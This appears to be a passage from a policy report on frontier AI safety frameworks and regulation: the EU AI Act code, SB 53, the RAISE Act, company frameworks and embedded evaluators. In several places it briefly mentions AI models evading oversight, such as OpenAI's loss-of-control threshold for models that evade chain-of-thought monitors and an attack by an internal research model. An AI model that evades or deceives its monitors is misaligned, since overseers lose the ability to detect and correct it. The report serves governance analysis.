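Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined how much such policies commit companies to do. They drew up 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, weighted them, and scored the policies of 12 AI companies against them. For each of the 780 scores, they gave quotations from the policy, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

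Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Area | Median score | Combined best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The largest gap is in governance, perhaps because companies can borrow governance methods from older industries, while researchers are still inventing ways to measure AI risks. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audits. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used phrases such as "may consider" when describing important actions like pausing development.

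Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments, not their safety, so a company that wrote a detailed promise and ignored it could score higher than one that did more than it had written down. They also acknowledge that scoring requires judgment. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy that it has since replaced with version 3.0.

### The EU's code of practice

In the European Union, some of these promises have become legal duties. The EU's AI Act applies special rules to general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers can show they comply by signing a code of practice. The code's safety and security chapter requires each signatory to write a framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The framework has to cover four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation,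 loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

A signatory has to test a model's safeguards, evaluate the model with methods good enough to draw out its abilities, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company can't put the model on the market until it has reduced the risk. It also has to send the AI Office a report with its results and reasoning, and report any serious incidents. The deadline for reporting an incident is two days for a severe disruption of critical infrastructure, for example, and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

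Independent outsiders also have to evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The second exception could become important, because few organizations can test the most capable models.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict it or take it off the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code lets a developer define acceptable risk for itself, so the rules' effect depends heavily on whether the Commission is willing to challenge that definition.

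OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how a company turns these duties into procedures. It is both OpenAI's public summary for the EU code and its safety framework under Californian law. It covers harms such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI defines three levels of danger for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. A model reaches the second level for loss of control if it works roughly as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought.

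OpenAI documents why it accepts a risk and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. An outsider can compare such conditions with later events. But OpenAI gives no number for acceptable risk, so readers can't tell how likely 50 deaths would have to be to stop a release. It describes most of its levels for loss of control as exploratory. For harmful manipulation, it expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests before it.

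The framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases," models it uses internally, where the risk comes from models evading oversight. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so it is unclear whether the framework would cover it.

### American laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that also covers internal use. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

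A $1 million penalty is small for a large developer. A company with a hypothetical $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every ten minutes. Under the EU's rules, the same company could be fined $1.5 billion. Fines aren't the only deterrent, since a legal finding against a company can also damage its reputation or lead to lawsuits.

Punishing companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now keep a compliance document separate from their more ambitious safety policy, so either could abandon part of the ambitious policy without necessarily breaking the law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi), the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticizes Anthropic for being the first to write such a document, and for including no binding provisions on internal use. Companies may have a legitimate reason to keep two documents,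 because laws and company policies define the dangers differently. But the penalty applies to the compliance document, where a company has the most reason to be cautious about what it promises.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar to SB 53 but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. California added laws on audits in 2026, and Illinois will require audits from 2028.

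In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement for the companies to police themselves. The companies are to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a responsible board committee, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

| Rule | Who decides whether the risk is acceptable | Outside check | Penalty |
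|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's leadership | If OpenAI thinks it is warranted and feasible | None in the policy |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Required for some redacted reports, or if the trust requests it | None in the policy |
| EU AI Act and code | Developer, but the Commission can intervene | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Up to 3% of revenue, or removal from the market |
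| California's SB 53 | Developer | Reports to the state | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer | Reports to the state | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | Developer | Outside auditor | None |

Federal legislation was still at the proposal stage in November 2026. Thezvi discusses a leaked draft bill by Anthropic, a variation on the proposed Frontier Act. The draft would have replaced much state law with federal rules, and Calvin thought it set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model. Thezvi did not think the draft was clearly better than passing no law.

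At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed laws that sound stronger. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* bases them on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside each company, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of progress. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, government agencies or licensed organizations would test models, and regulators could block training and internal use as well as releases. These laws would fill the largest gap in the American rules, provided the final wording let regulators act on uncertain evidence. Thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei also opposes broad limits on state laws.

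### Commercial pressure as a common cause

Governance is less independent of the technical layers than it might seem, because the same company often writes the threshold, runs the test, makes the decision and pays for the safeguards. If the company is in a hurry to release a model, all four can get worse at once. The developer's legal duties still apply, however, if the model deceives its monitors.

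As a hypothetical example, suppose each of these four steps works 95% of the time. A dangerous model then gets the right response about 81% of the time. If a launch deadline lowers each step to 80%, that falls to about 41%. Someone who examined only one step would see a moderate decline and might not realize that the overall protection had roughly halved.

Mild evidence suggests that schedules affect tests. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some evaluations had lacked basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. One set was also three days late. The company judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. The longer interval was probably sensible, but it also makes a sudden gain in ability easier to miss.

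The financial stakes have since grown much larger, and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. Calvin doubts its priorities partly because of its $500 billion in deals for computing power and its heavy spending on faster AI research. Amodei answered by listing expensive choices Anthropic had made, including delaying Claude Mythos, applying strict biology filters, supporting SB 53 and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Thezvi accepts that these choices came at a substantial cost but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

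In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco reports (2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Mathur adds that the company delayed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He considered six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead.

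OpenAI has also paused training and canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions are evidence that companies will sometimes accept a delay. But OpenAI's pauses followed serious problems, and Anthropic's came while it was asking for laws that would slow its competitors too. The public also rarely hears about delays that staff proposed and executives rejected.

Competition can favor safety. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top," in which Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says other companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few candidates mention it. He concedes that Anthropic has more influence when it leads, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the field. Thezvi thinks speeding up the field to gain this influence is a poor trade if even the best company's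 safeguards are inadequate.

Employees can also resist pressure from inside. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with regular staff, accepts anonymous complaints and promises not to use contracts to stop people from raising safety concerns. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. These measures make it harder to hide a bad result, but they work less well if most employees agree with a risky decision or expect to profit from it.

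### Evaluators inside the company

METR has embedded evaluators at Anthropic with employee-level access, and OpenAI has promised to admit outsiders on the same terms. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat, says the embedded work at Anthropic is separate from METR's study of the company's research speed. He thinks the study shows why embedded evaluators are useful, since reviewers with more access form a clearer picture.

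The main benefit is that evaluators can ask questions the company hasn't thought of. An evaluator inside Anthropic, for example, could have checked whether the classifiers covered the contractors' platforms. At OpenAI, an evaluator with access to alerts could have asked in June why agents had internet access.

But access doesn't give evaluators authority. American regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks, but those examiners work for the government, which can order a bank to change. An embedded AI evaluator can warn executives and perhaps the public, but can't order changes and needs the company's permission to stay. In the earlier example, an outsider who caught half of the chain's failures would raise its success rate under pressure from 41% to 70%. If redactions or a fear of losing access meant the outsider caught only a fifth, the rate would rise to 53%.

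Anthropic's rules for the outside reviewers of its risk reports address some of these problems. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to anyone there, and they shouldn't depend entirely on such companies for their income. They can publish criticism if they don't reveal confidential information. Under version 3.0, though, a review was mandatory only when a report both covered a model that could dramatically accelerate research and had redactions that kept readers from judging its conclusions. METR reviewed several reports before Anthropic had declared the capability threshold met, so the company has done more than its rules required.

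Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months may come to share the staff's assumptions or hope for a job there. Rotating them would reduce this risk, but they would lose some of the knowledge that makes them useful. Funding that the company doesn't control and a legal right of access would help more, because evaluators could then report an unwelcome finding without risking their access.
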